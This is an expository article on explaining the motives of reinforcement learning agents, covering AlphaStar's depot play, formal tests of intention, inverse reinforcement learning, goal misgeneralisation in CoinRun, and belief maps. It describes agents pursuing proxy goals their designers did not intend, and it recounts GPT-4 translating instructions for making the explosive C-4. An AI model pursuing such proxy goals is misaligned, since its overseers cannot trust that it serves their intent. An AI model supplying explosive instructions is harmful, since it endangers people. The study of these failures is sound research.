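# Reporting the motives behind a game-playing reinforcement learning agent's actions: methods and their limits

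## What counts as an agent's reason for an action

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number that scores what happens, and training adjusts the agent so that it collects higher scores. Such agents have mastered chess and Go and have reached the top league of human players in the strategy game StarCraft II. Training gives an agent a rule for choosing actions but no statement of what an action is for, so anyone who wants such a statement has to extract it afterwards or build the capacity for it into the agent. The field that works on this problem is called explainable reinforcement learning, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers.

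Every method in the field depends on some idea of what a correct answer would look like. An episode from StarCraft II shows why that idea needs refining. AlphaStar is an agent that the AI company DeepMind built to play the full game. DeepMind (2019) announced that it ranked above 99.8% of active players, and released its match replays. One building, the supply depot, can be lowered into the ground. According to the StarCraft wiki on Fandom, ground units can walk over a lowered depot, but a raised one blocks their path. Players therefore line up depots across the entrance to their base and raise them when an attack comes.

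A StarCraft player who had watched AlphaStar's games described in an online forum how the agent used depots. It had placed them in front of its base, but they did not form a proper wall, and enemy units ran in. AlphaStar then raised the depots, with the attackers already inside. The player thought the agent had learned to build depots at the front and to raise them under attack, but had not learned the reason that connects the two.

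A human player who built the same wall would say it was to keep the enemy out, but AlphaStar built it too late for that. The agent may have been trying to shut out reinforcements or trap the raiders, though a wall with a gap does neither well. The action may also have had no purpose.

### What a game-playing agent computes

A handful of terms recur in everything that follows. They are standard, and Saulières sets most of them out in much the same notation.

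- The state $s_t \in S$ is the situation at time step $t$.
- The action $a_t \in A$ is what the agent does there.
- The policy $\pi(a \mid s) = P(a_t = a \mid s_t = s)$ is the rule by which the agent picks actions, usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each one.
- The reward $r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$ is the number that the agent receives in training.
- Discounting makes later rewards count for less. The agent's total from time $t$ onwards is $G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.
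- The Q-value $Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a]$ is the total future reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. An agent has only an estimate of it.

Q-learning, a common algorithm that Saulières also describes, improves the estimate after every step. It first calculates a slightly better-informed estimate, $y = r_t + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s_{t+1}, b)$, from the reward received and the best estimate for the next state, where $b$ ranges over the actions available there. It then moves the old estimate part of the way towards $y$: $Q_{\text{new}}(s_t, a_t) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s_t, a_t) + \alpha y$. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, determines how far the estimate moves. Because a Q-value combines all expected future rewards into a single number, a higher Q-value for raising the depots than for leaving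 them down does not show where the advantage comes from.

AlphaStar differs from this textbook picture. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe its policy in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. The policy takes in everything the agent has observed and done since the match began (and, in training, sometimes a summary of a human strategy) and chooses among roughly $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step. The only reward comes at the end of the match and is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discount, so raising a depot earns nothing in itself. A second output of the network, the value function, predicts the final result, and training uses this prediction to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. The value function isn't needed during an actual match, so AlphaStar can raise its depots without estimating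 how much this will help.

Unlike AlphaStar, a planner has an explicit model $p(s' \mid s, a)$ of how the game responds to each action. It can run the model forward to predict that raised depots will stop attackers and lowered depots will let them in, then choose between the two. Because this comparison produces the choice, we can read the planner's reason from it. Vinyals and colleagues call AlphaStar's approach model-free and count this as a strength, because imperfect models of the game hamper agents that search ahead.

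People disagree about whether a model-free agent might nonetheless reason internally. *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress*, a forum post that appeared days after the paper, argued that training merely arrives at the policy a reasoning agent would have had, through a very computation-heavy process of eliminating inferior strategies. A commenter objected that causal reasoning is just another kind of computation, which training could eventually find. The objection seems right in that a design without a model does not prove that the trained network lacks one, but only examining the network's internals could show that it has one.

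### Four meanings of "motive"

Someone who asks for AlphaStar's motive may be asking about the training reward. In that sense, AlphaStar raised the depots to win. The same answer fits every action in every match, so it cannot explain why the agent raised the depots rather than leaving them down. It is also not entirely accurate, because Vinyals and colleagues also rewarded the agent for following build orders from human games and penalized it whenever its action probabilities departed from those of a network that imitated human players. Such training can preserve an action because it looks like human play, even if it contributes little to winning.

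More often, people use "reason" to mean the outcome the agent expects, for example that building these depots will keep the attackers out. For the agent to have a reason in this sense, some part of it must forecast that outcome. None of the components DeepMind designed makes such a forecast, since the value function predicts only the result of the match.

A different kind of reason would be a goal represented in the network, meaning a pattern of internal activity that stands for a state of affairs, such as a closed entrance, and steers many different actions towards it. An agent with that goal should also close the gap in its wall before the attack. AlphaStar did not, which is weak evidence against such a goal. The evidence comes from one game, and the observer thought that placing buildings well is much harder to learn than producing units, so the agent may have had the goal but lacked the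 skill.

Another possible explanation is habit, in which an action follows a cue because it worked in the past. Raising the depots when attackers come helps any player with a sound wall. AlphaStar may have copied the habit from human players who benefited from it, since its training began with imitation of 971,000 human replays. DeepMind later tested three versions on the public server: one with imitation training only, one from the middle of reinforcement learning and one from the end. The imitation-only version had never received a reward for winning, yet it ranked above 84% of human players. If that version played the depot game, the training reward cannot explain the action. Reinforcement learning did not remove blunders of this sort, however. In another match, AlphaStar boxed in its own units with factories, destroyed one building and began rebuilding it before the units could leave.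 Viewers traced that replay to the version from the middle of reinforcement learning.

Habit fits the depot game best. The timing is evidence against a sound forecast, and the gap is evidence against a goal of closing the entrance. But this is still a judgement about which explanation fits the footage.

### A formal test of intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the simple idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. They then give a case where this criterion fails. A man plants a bomb to kill two people, and either death would be reason enough for him. If the bomb had no effect on one of them, he would still plant it to kill the other, so by this criterion he intends neither death.

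Their definition therefore works with sets of outcomes. Let $a$ be the agent's action, $REF(a)$ a reference set of alternatives, and $u$ the agent's utility, a number for how good a result is by its own lights. The agent intends to affect an outcome if that outcome belongs to a set $O$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}[u(a)] \;\le\; \max_{a' \in REF(a)} \mathbb{E}[u(a' \text{ with } O \text{ fixed as it would be under } a)],$$

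and no smaller part of $O$ satisfies the same inequality. In words: once the outcomes in $O$ are certain anyway, some alternative is at least as good. The demand for the smallest such set keeps mere side effects out.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to machine-learning systems. In one of its examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would have left the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still have lit the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he intended the payout and not the loss of the car. The paper's version also fixes a fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's second definition, which covers intending one particular result. That definition can imply that an agent intends things it has no power over, such as a video recommender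 "intending" that a viewer fall asleep with the app running.

Applying the test to the depots requires the agent's own estimates of its chances. The figures below are invented for illustration, and the utility is the chance of winning.

| Option | Attackers approaching, wall complete | Attackers inside, wall has a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the depots | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Leave them lowered | 0.40 | 0.30 |
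| Leave them lowered, with the attackers' position (inside or outside) fixed as it would be after raising | 0.62 | 0.30 |

When the wall is complete, raising the depots is better than leaving them down. This advantage disappears once the attackers are sure to stay outside (0.62 for leaving the depots down, 0.60 for raising them), because AlphaStar's own units can still use the entrance if the depots are down. Keeping the attackers out is therefore the intended outcome. When the attackers are already inside, leaving the depots down is as good as raising them even before any outcome is fixed, so the smallest set that satisfies the inequality is empty and the action has no intended outcome.

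An agent's intention depends on what it believes, whether or not the action succeeds. Suppose that AlphaStar's estimate for raising the depots was 0.35 because a second wave of attackers seemed to be coming. It would then have intended to shut out the second wave, whether or not there was a gap. The intention also depends on which alternatives the action is compared with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Compared with having no job, he intends both results. Compared with another job at the same pay that would have pleased his parents, he intends only to impress her. An agent with $10^{26}$ options per step has no obvious set of alternatives to compare against, so a reported intention means little unless the report also states the alternative, such as leaving the depots lowered or pulling back the army to fight.

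Nobody can read such estimates off AlphaStar. For cases like this, Ward and colleagues offer a version that relies only on behaviour. If the agent acts differently once an outcome is fixed in the environment, it intended that outcome. They prove that this agrees with the belief-based definition for an agent that behaves optimally under every such change and switches policy only for a strict gain. Trained networks do not meet that standard exactly, but Ward and colleagues still consider the test informative and apply it to agents that play CoinRun, a video game about collecting a coin. One agent ran on to the end of the level even when the coin was placed directly in front of it, so getting the coin had not been its reason for running there.

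An investigator could do the same with the depots by loading the match shortly before the attack, blocking the entrance with an impassable obstacle, and checking whether the agent becomes less likely to raise the depots. The attackers must stay in view. If the investigator secured the base by deleting the enemy army, an agent that raised depots purely out of habit at the sight of attackers would also become less likely to raise them, and the investigator would wrongly infer an intention.

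Changing the situation can also have unintended effects. Ward and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it complied. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may instead have made GPT-4 recognise what the text was about. An obstacle that never occurs in normal StarCraft could similarly disrupt AlphaStar's play.

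### Programs that store their intentions

Belief-desire-intention programs, an older kind of agent, make much of this unnecessary because they keep separate records of the agent's beliefs, its desires, and its intentions, which are the desires it has committed to pursuing. They draw on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of practical reasoning. On each loop, the program collects events, generates options, adds selected options to its intentions, and executes the matching plans from a programmer-written library. It then discards intentions that have succeeded or become impossible.

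A StarCraft program built this way might hold the belief "attackers approaching", the intention "keep the entrance closed" and the plan "raise depots", and it could print all three. Once the attackers are inside, it should drop the intention. If it still raised the depots, the log would show an outdated belief or a badly written plan. Readers can trust the printout because the program acts on the same records it prints. But most implementations don't represent goals explicitly, separately from plans and intentions, so the larger purpose behind a plan may be known only to the programmer.

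The architecture also has no built-in way to learn from experience. Ward and colleagues add that such frameworks treat intention as a basic component and combine poorly with statistical learning, so they are unsuitable for judging what a trained network intends. AlphaStar, for example, does not store a record of intentions that a report could reproduce.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Any explanation of why AlphaStar raised its depots therefore has to come from somewhere other than such a record, and it can be good in two different ways. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led to the model's decision. They were writing about language-processing software, but the distinction does not depend on the type of software. *Aligning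 Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) explains that an explanation can be convincing whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model's decision was correct.

The explanation "It raised the depots to wall off the base" is highly plausible to anyone who knows StarCraft and has not noticed the timing. If the action was a habit copied from human replays, that explanation is unfaithful, even in the many games where the depots went up in time and the wall held, though the good timing makes the error harder to spot. "It raises depots when attackers appear, as the players it imitated did" is less interesting but quite possibly the faithful explanation.

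Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a program that learns to generate explanations from ones that people wrote. Its explanations will tend to sound right, but nothing ensures that they match how the model they describe works. They also warn against asking people to rate faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and not need the explanation. An explanation that helps its users is not necessarily faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with it, because they could use the highlights to tell when the model was right, but they would learn nothing about how the model works.

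They propose asking how faithful an explanation is, and in which situations, rather than treating any imperfect explanation as worthless, because any account simpler than the network leaves something out and will be wrong on some inputs. The rule about attackers and depots might hold in nearly every ordinary match but fail in a few strange positions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary between tasks or models.

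## Inferring a goal from behaviour alone

People who watched AlphaStar's replays had to guess its goals from its actions alone. Two methods replace such guesses with calculations, using only a record of what the agent did. Inverse planning ranks a list of possible goals by how well each accounts for the actions. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a complete reward function under which the behaviour would make sense.

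### Ranking candidate goals

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, presented the method as a theory of how people read each other's intentions. It assumes that an agent usually takes efficient steps towards its goal but sometimes errs. Let $g$ be a candidate goal, and let $Q_g(s,a)$ be the negative of the expected cost of reaching it if the agent starts with action $a$ in state $s$. The probability of each action is then

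$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_g(s,a))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta\, Q_g(s,b))}.$$

The number $\beta$ sets how reliable the agent is. At zero it acts at random, and at high values it almost always takes the cheapest route. Bayes' rule turns this around to give the probability of a goal once we have seen the actions:

$$P(g \mid a_1, \dots, a_n) \;\propto\; P(g) \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(a_t \mid s_t, g),$$

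where $P(g)$ is how likely the goal seemed beforehand.

In an invented example, a scout moves one square at a time north, south, east or west, and each step gives a reward of $-1$. The enemy's main base is three squares east and three north of the scout, and a second base is three east and three south. Both targets seem equally likely at first, and $\beta$ is 1. Whichever base the scout is heading for, two of the four moves bring it closer. The other two add two steps to the trip, one out and one back, so each is $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$ times as likely as a helpful move. Each helpful move therefore has a probability of 0.44, and each unhelpful one 0.06.

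| Scout's move | Probability if heading for main base | Probability if heading for second base | Odds, main to second | Chance of main base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| East | 0.44 | 0.44 | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| North | 0.44 | 0.06 | 7.4 : 1 | 88% |
| North | 0.44 | 0.06 | 55 : 1 | 98% |

The step east suits both targets, so it doesn't help us infer which one the scout is heading for. The steps north are evidence that it isn't heading for the second base, because they would be mistakes on the way there.

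The 98% depends on the investigator's choices. If scouts had previously visited the main base only one time in ten, the same moves would give 86%. If we assumed the scout was much less reliable, with $\beta = 0.25$, they would give 73%. The list of candidates matters even more. If it also included a hidden base one square east and five north, as likely beforehand as the other two, the chance of the main base would drop to 28%. The hidden base would have a 72% chance, because the scout's moves fit a trip there even better.

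Baker and colleagues compared such calculations with human judgement. Sixteen people watched short animations of a dot moving through a maze and rated which of three marked places it was heading for. They gave two goals similar ratings while the path suited both equally, then settled on one once the dot turned towards it. They also considered what the dot could have done, rating a goal less likely if the dot went around a wall when a gap offered a shorter way there. A version of the model in which goals can change along the way predicted the ratings best.

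This is good evidence that people find inverse planning's explanations plausible, but not that the explanations are faithful when the agent is a trained network. The experimenters told participants that each dot was an alien moving towards a goal, and the formula is built on the same assumption. A scout following a fixed patrol route copied from human players could make the same three moves, and the calculation would still assign a high probability to one target.

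### Recovering a whole reward function

A scout's possible targets can be listed, but an agent that plays a full game may be balancing many goals at once. Inverse reinforcement learning uses the agent's behaviour to estimate its reward function, which is how much it gains or loses in every situation. According to the online forum LessWrong, the computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, partly because humans and animals have no reward function that can be looked up. Even when designers publish the reward they used in training, as DeepMind did for AlphaStar, the reward that best fits the agent's behaviour can be different.

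Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the observed policy is optimal and asked which rewards would make it so. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* recounts, they proved a test for this. Call the action that the policy takes $a_1$, let $R$ list the reward in each state, and let $P_a$ be the table of probabilities with which action $a$ leads from each state to each other state. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action $a$,

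$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0$$

in every state, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The product $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ is the total future reward the agent can expect from each state if it keeps to its policy. The condition therefore requires that the chosen action lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as any other action would.

If $R$ is zero everywhere, both sides of the inequality are zero, so the condition holds for any policy. An agent with this reward gains nothing from any action, so every policy is optimal for it. A reward of zero everywhere is therefore always consistent with the observed behaviour.

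Ng and Russell dealt with this by preferring some rewards to others. They looked for a reward under which the observed action beats the next best one by as much as possible, and they penalised large rewards, so that most states end up with none. For the scout, this would probably put a single reward on the main base. That answer is simple because the investigator preferred simple rewards. An agent with many small rewards scattered over the map could have taken the same route.

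Later methods dropped the assumption of perfect play. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes the most popular version at the time, in which the agent chooses better actions more often, but not always, much as in the scout example. This rules out the zero reward for any agent that shows a preference, since an agent with nothing to gain would pick its actions at random, but many other rewards still fit the agent's behaviour.

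### Different rewards, identical behaviour

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much remains undetermined even with unlimited data. One source of ambiguity is called potential shaping. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ as follows:

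$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a whole match, each added $\gamma\,\Phi(s')$ cancels the next step's $-\Phi$ after discounting, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. The discounted total reward shifts by the same amount for every course of play from that start, so the added terms don't change which one is best.

If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\Phi$ is 5 on a watchtower and 0 elsewhere, the changed reward adds 4.5 when the scout steps onto the tower and subtracts 5 when it leaves. If the scout leaves at the next step, the loss of 5 is discounted once to 4.5 and cancels the gain. If it stays for good, it loses 0.5 at every later step, and the discounted losses also add up to 4.5. An observer who sees the scout climb the tower cannot tell whether it gets a reward for being there.

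Behaviour is also ambiguous when an action's result is uncertain, because the agent's choice depends only on the average reward. If an attack succeeds half the time, a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure averages 0.5, and so does a reward of −1 for success and 2 for failure. The agent would attack equally readily under either, even though the second rewards failure more than success. Knowing the agent's exact Q-values would not be enough to tell these rewards apart.

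The two rewards have different averages if the game changes. When the attack succeeds 80% of the time, the first averages 0.8 and the second −0.4. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward inferred under one set of odds can imply practically anything about actions whose odds have since changed. This result holds only if the reward can depend on what happens next, as well as on the state and action. But a statement such as "it attacked to destroy the base" is about what happens next, so an account of motives can hardly avoid the problem by ruling out such rewards.

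If the agent plays perfectly, even more goals could explain its behaviour. Its play shows which action is best but not by how much, and it reveals very little about rewards in situations the agent never enters.

An engineer who wants to train a second agent to play the same game in the same way can use any of the matching rewards, but which one is chosen matters a great deal to someone who asks why the agent attacked, because the reward is supposed to explain the attack.

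Watching the agent in several versions of the game would rule out some possible goals, as the change from 50% to 80% does for the attack. People can also provide data by saying which of two clips of play they prefer. If they make more mistakes when the clips are closer in value, their error rate shows how far apart the values are. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited comparisons of this kind, between clips of any length, would determine the reward for everything that can happen in the game. But AlphaStar only outputs game actions, so nobody can ask it to compare clips.

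### Separating goals from competence

All of these calculations depend on an assumption about how well the agent pursues its goal. AlphaStar's late depots could be a clumsy attempt to keep the attackers out or a well-timed attempt to trap them. The same action fits either of these opposite goals, depending on the level of skill assumed.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, generalise this. They describe an agent by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into a policy and includes the agent's biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the whole policy $\pi$ can conclude only that $p(R) = \pi$. Every reward satisfies this equation for some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output $\pi$.

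Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest pair of planner and reward does not help to identify the agent's goal. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward turns a program for any pair that fits into a program for the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. But some absurd pairs are almost as simple as the policy. One combines the planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero. Another combines a planner that picks the action with the largest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy does.

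Choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour cannot establish even whether the agent wants something or its opposite. Any sensible account of the agent can be changed by reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner minimise reward instead of maximising it. An expert player is then described as wanting to lose but being extremely bad at it. This account predicts the same behaviour as the original, and the program that expresses it is barely longer.

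Program length depends on the programming language, and the proofs assume a language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that any sensible account of a human being is much more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. Despite these limits, their central point holds, because a preference for simplicity gives no positive reason to choose the sensible account.

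More observation does not help here, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. Knowing the training reward does not help much either, because training scores behaviour, and the expert and the hopeless loser behave identically. An assumption that does not come from the agent's behaviour would help, for example that the agent is roughly competent or that some goals are more likely than others. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and point out that people must share many of them, since they often agree about each other's motives.

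It is doubtful that the assumptions people make about each other suit a neural network. Armstrong and Mindermann were studying humans, who plainly have preferences, so they could dismiss the planner that ignores all rewards as degenerate. For AlphaStar's depots, that planner amounts to the explanation that the agent acts out of habit, which may well be right.

### The coin at the end of the level

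In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues tested the natural assumption that a trained agent pursues the reward it received in training. They used CoinRun, the coin-collecting game that Ward and colleagues later used for their behavioural test of intention. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well agents handle levels they have not seen before. The character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles that kill on contact to reach a single coin at the far right.

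Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. The only reward was a coin worth 10 points, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. In the test levels, they moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its designers intended.

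Counting collected coins alone would have made the failure look like partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), a replication with the same amount of training, the agent picked up the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent did so in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way to the end of the level. *CoinRun* suggests that the trained agent's small lead may come from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck.

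Like the scout's step east, the training levels provide almost no evidence about which goal the agent has. An agent that wants the coin and an agent that wants to go right both run to the right-hand end, so by Bayes' rule each level multiplies the odds between the two goals by about one. A hundred thousand levels leave the odds where they began. The agent learned to jump and dodge from the enormous variety of obstacles, but that variety did not help distinguish the coin from the end of the level.

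The ambiguity also affects the agent's training. If two goals earn the same reward in every training level, the reward does not favour the one its designers intended. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent will then tend to learn whichever goal is easier, and "go right" seems to be easier than "find the coin".

Levels that separate the two goals help with this. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in only 2% of the training levels, agents became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent learned to find coins anywhere after training on levels with coins spread over the rightmost fifth. The amount of variety needed depends on the game, though. In a maze where a mouse looks for cheese, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese within a growing area of the top right corner, and the agent kept relying on location until the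 area was quite large.

Moving the coin rules out "get the coin" as the agent's goal but does not establish "go right", because the agent might have been running towards the wall that the coin had always been next to. To test this, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it kept going right.

Like AlphaStar's network, this one also contained a value function, and its estimates suggested a different goal. They were highest when the character stood just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was present made no discernible difference. An investigator who inferred the agent's goal from these estimates would have concluded that the goal was to reach the wall, and would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop there.

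In a further experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where keys opened chests and only opening a chest earned a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless. Anyone who had watched only the training mazes would have said that the agent wanted keys in order to open chests, but that purpose would have been the observer's assumption, and nothing in those mazes would have exposed the mistake.

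Langosco and colleagues also tried to calculate the probability that an agent has a goal at all. They used a method that compares how probable the agent's path would be if some goal guided it with how probable it would be if it came from a "device", which follows fixed rules for reacting to what is in front of it. In a simple grid world, a path that led efficiently to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it hit a familiar route.

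Interpreting the scout's fixed patrol requires this comparison, but the test was easy. Langosco and colleagues generated the paths from explicit rules, so the right answers were known, and their device's only input was the type of square directly ahead. A habit like AlphaStar's can depend on everything on the screen, so it is much harder to distinguish from a goal. The researchers add that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large and complex environments.

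## Recording the outcomes and rewards an agent expects

Goals are hard to infer from behaviour partly because ordinary training keeps little of what it calculates. Each Q-learning update uses the state that an action led to and the reward it earned, but stores only a new estimate of total future reward. Several methods change training to also store what makes up this total, such as the states the agent expects to reach or the kinds of reward it expects to receive. Saulières counts 16 works that present an agent's expected outcomes as future states and 10 that present them as rewards. With these methods, an investigator can look up an expectation instead of guessing it from play, though the agent does not always use the stored expectation to choose its action.

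### Two futures with the same value

In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) aim to report the outcome an agent is trying to achieve, meaning the future states that make one action look better than another. They first argue that nobody can recover these states from an agent trained in the usual way.

Their example is a game that lasts two moves. From the start, $s_0$, the agent goes up to $s_1$ or down to $s_2$, and then goes up or down once more. Going up twice earns 2 points and so does going down twice, while a mixed route earns 1. Without discounting, a fully trained agent has the same Q-value for both first moves:

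$$Q(s_0, \text{up}) = Q(s_0, \text{down}) = 2.$$

A reader cannot tell from the number 2 whether the agent expects to pass through $s_1$ or $s_2$. Yau and colleagues conclude that no after-the-fact method can guarantee a correct explanation in general, including when a game has several equally good policies.

Their proof supports a narrower conclusion, because it concerns what someone can learn from a single value. An investigator who has the whole table of Q-values and knows where each move leads can work out much more. After going up, the agent has a Q-value of 2 for going up again and 1 for going down, so it will go up again. Only the first move is uncertain, because its two Q-values are tied and the agent breaks ties arbitrarily. The agent may therefore have no settled expectation before it moves.

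An investigator can also use information other than Q-values. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) take a finished policy and learn from experience of the game what tends to follow each action, without needing the policy's internals or a model of the game. The theorem does not rule out this after-the-fact account of expected outcomes, because the account describes what the policy will in fact bring about, which may differ from what the agent has learned to expect.

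### Belief maps

Yau and colleagues propose recording the expected future while the agent learns. Their "belief map" $H(s,a)$ is a table with an entry for every combination of state and action in the game. Each entry is the number of times the agent expects to take that action in that state, if it starts with action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted as rewards are. Whenever training updates a Q-value, it updates the matching map too:

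$$H(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,H(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left(\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t} + \gamma\, H(s_{t+1}, b^*)\right).$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t}$ is a table with a 1 for the state and action just visited and 0 everywhere else, and $b^*$ is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. The update is the same as the Q-learning update, but with this table in place of the reward.

In the two-move game, the finished map for going up has a 1 for going up from $s_0$ and another for going up from $s_1$. The map for going down has its second 1 at $s_2$, so the maps differ even though the two Q-values are equal.

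Yau and colleagues prove that the maps always match the Q-values, provided both start at zero and the reward depends only on the state and action. Let $R$ be the table of rewards, and let $H(s,a) \cdot R$ mean multiplying each expected number of visits by the reward for that visit and adding up the results. The claim is that $H(s,a) \cdot R = Q(s,a)$ after every update. It holds at the start, when both sides are zero. If it holds before an update, then

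$$\begin{aligned}
H_{\text{new}}(s_t,a_t)\cdot R &= (1-\alpha)\,H_{\text{old}}(s_t,a_t)\cdot R + \alpha\left(\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t}\cdot R + \gamma\, H(s_{t+1},b^*)\cdot R\right)\\
&= (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left(r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1},b^*)\right)\\
&= Q_{\text{new}}(s_t,a_t),
\end{aligned}$$

so it also holds afterwards.

The method is most useful when an agent has learned something false. In blackjack, a player draws cards ("hits") to get close to 21 without going over, or stops ("sticks"). Yau and colleagues compared a well-trained agent with one trained on a small, fixed set of past experience. Both held cards worth 7 against a dealer showing 5. The poorly trained agent's map gave more weight to going bust after a hit, which explains why it tended to stick too early. Simulating the game forward from the same position would show what happens when the agent plays on,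 but not its mistaken expectation.

An agent may expect an outcome without intending it. In the garage example, Bob may well have expected the fire to destroy Alice's car, and a belief map would include the wrecked car along with the insurance payout. Multiplying the map by the rewards would remove the car if Bob neither gained nor lost by its destruction, but it would also remove any step that matters only as a means. AlphaStar received its main reward for winning, so a closed entrance would add nothing to the total even if AlphaStar raised the depots only to close it. Telling these cases apart still requires asking whether the agent would have acted differently if the outcome had been certain to happen anyway.

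Belief maps also grow quickly as a game gains states and actions. Yau and colleagues tested them on Taxi, a small game about collecting and delivering a passenger, with 500 states and 6 actions. A complete record has 3,000 maps of 3,000 entries each, or nine million numbers. The maps revealed a case of the tie from their theorem, in which the agent had found two different but equally good policies. For larger games, they suggest mapping human concepts instead of raw states, so that a chess program might explain a move by citing the pinned knight it expects later.

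Yau and colleagues also trained neural networks to approximate the maps. Because a network starts with random weights, the map and the Q-value do not match initially, so the proof no longer applies. The networks' maps for Taxi were similar to the exact ones but fuzzier. They warn that with such networks the method could attribute the wrong intention to an agent, and that someone might then make a harmful "correction" to its behaviour.

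### One value for each kind of reward

The record can be much smaller if the designers have already divided the reward into meaningful parts. OpenAI's agent for the game Dota 2, for example, received a sum of more than ten kinds of reward, for things such as kills, deaths and net worth. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) proposed learning a separate Q-value $Q_c$ for each kind of reward $c$. The agent adds them up, $Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$, and takes the action with the highest sum.

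Suppose that an agent in a strategy game prefers attacking to defending, with these invented Q-values:

| Kind of reward | Attack | Defend | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy buildings destroyed | 50 | 10 | +40 |
| Enemy units destroyed | 45 | 20 | +25 |
| Minerals gathered | 15 | 10 | +5 |
| Own units lost | −55 | −10 | −45 |
| Own buildings lost | −10 | −5 | −5 |
| Total | 45 | 25 | +20 |

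The last column is what Juozapaitis and colleagues call a reward difference explanation. With a dozen kinds of reward it would be hard to take in, so they also look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. If $\Delta_c$ is the difference for reward $c$, the disadvantages add up to

$$d = \sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0} |\Delta_c| = 45 + 5 = 50,$$

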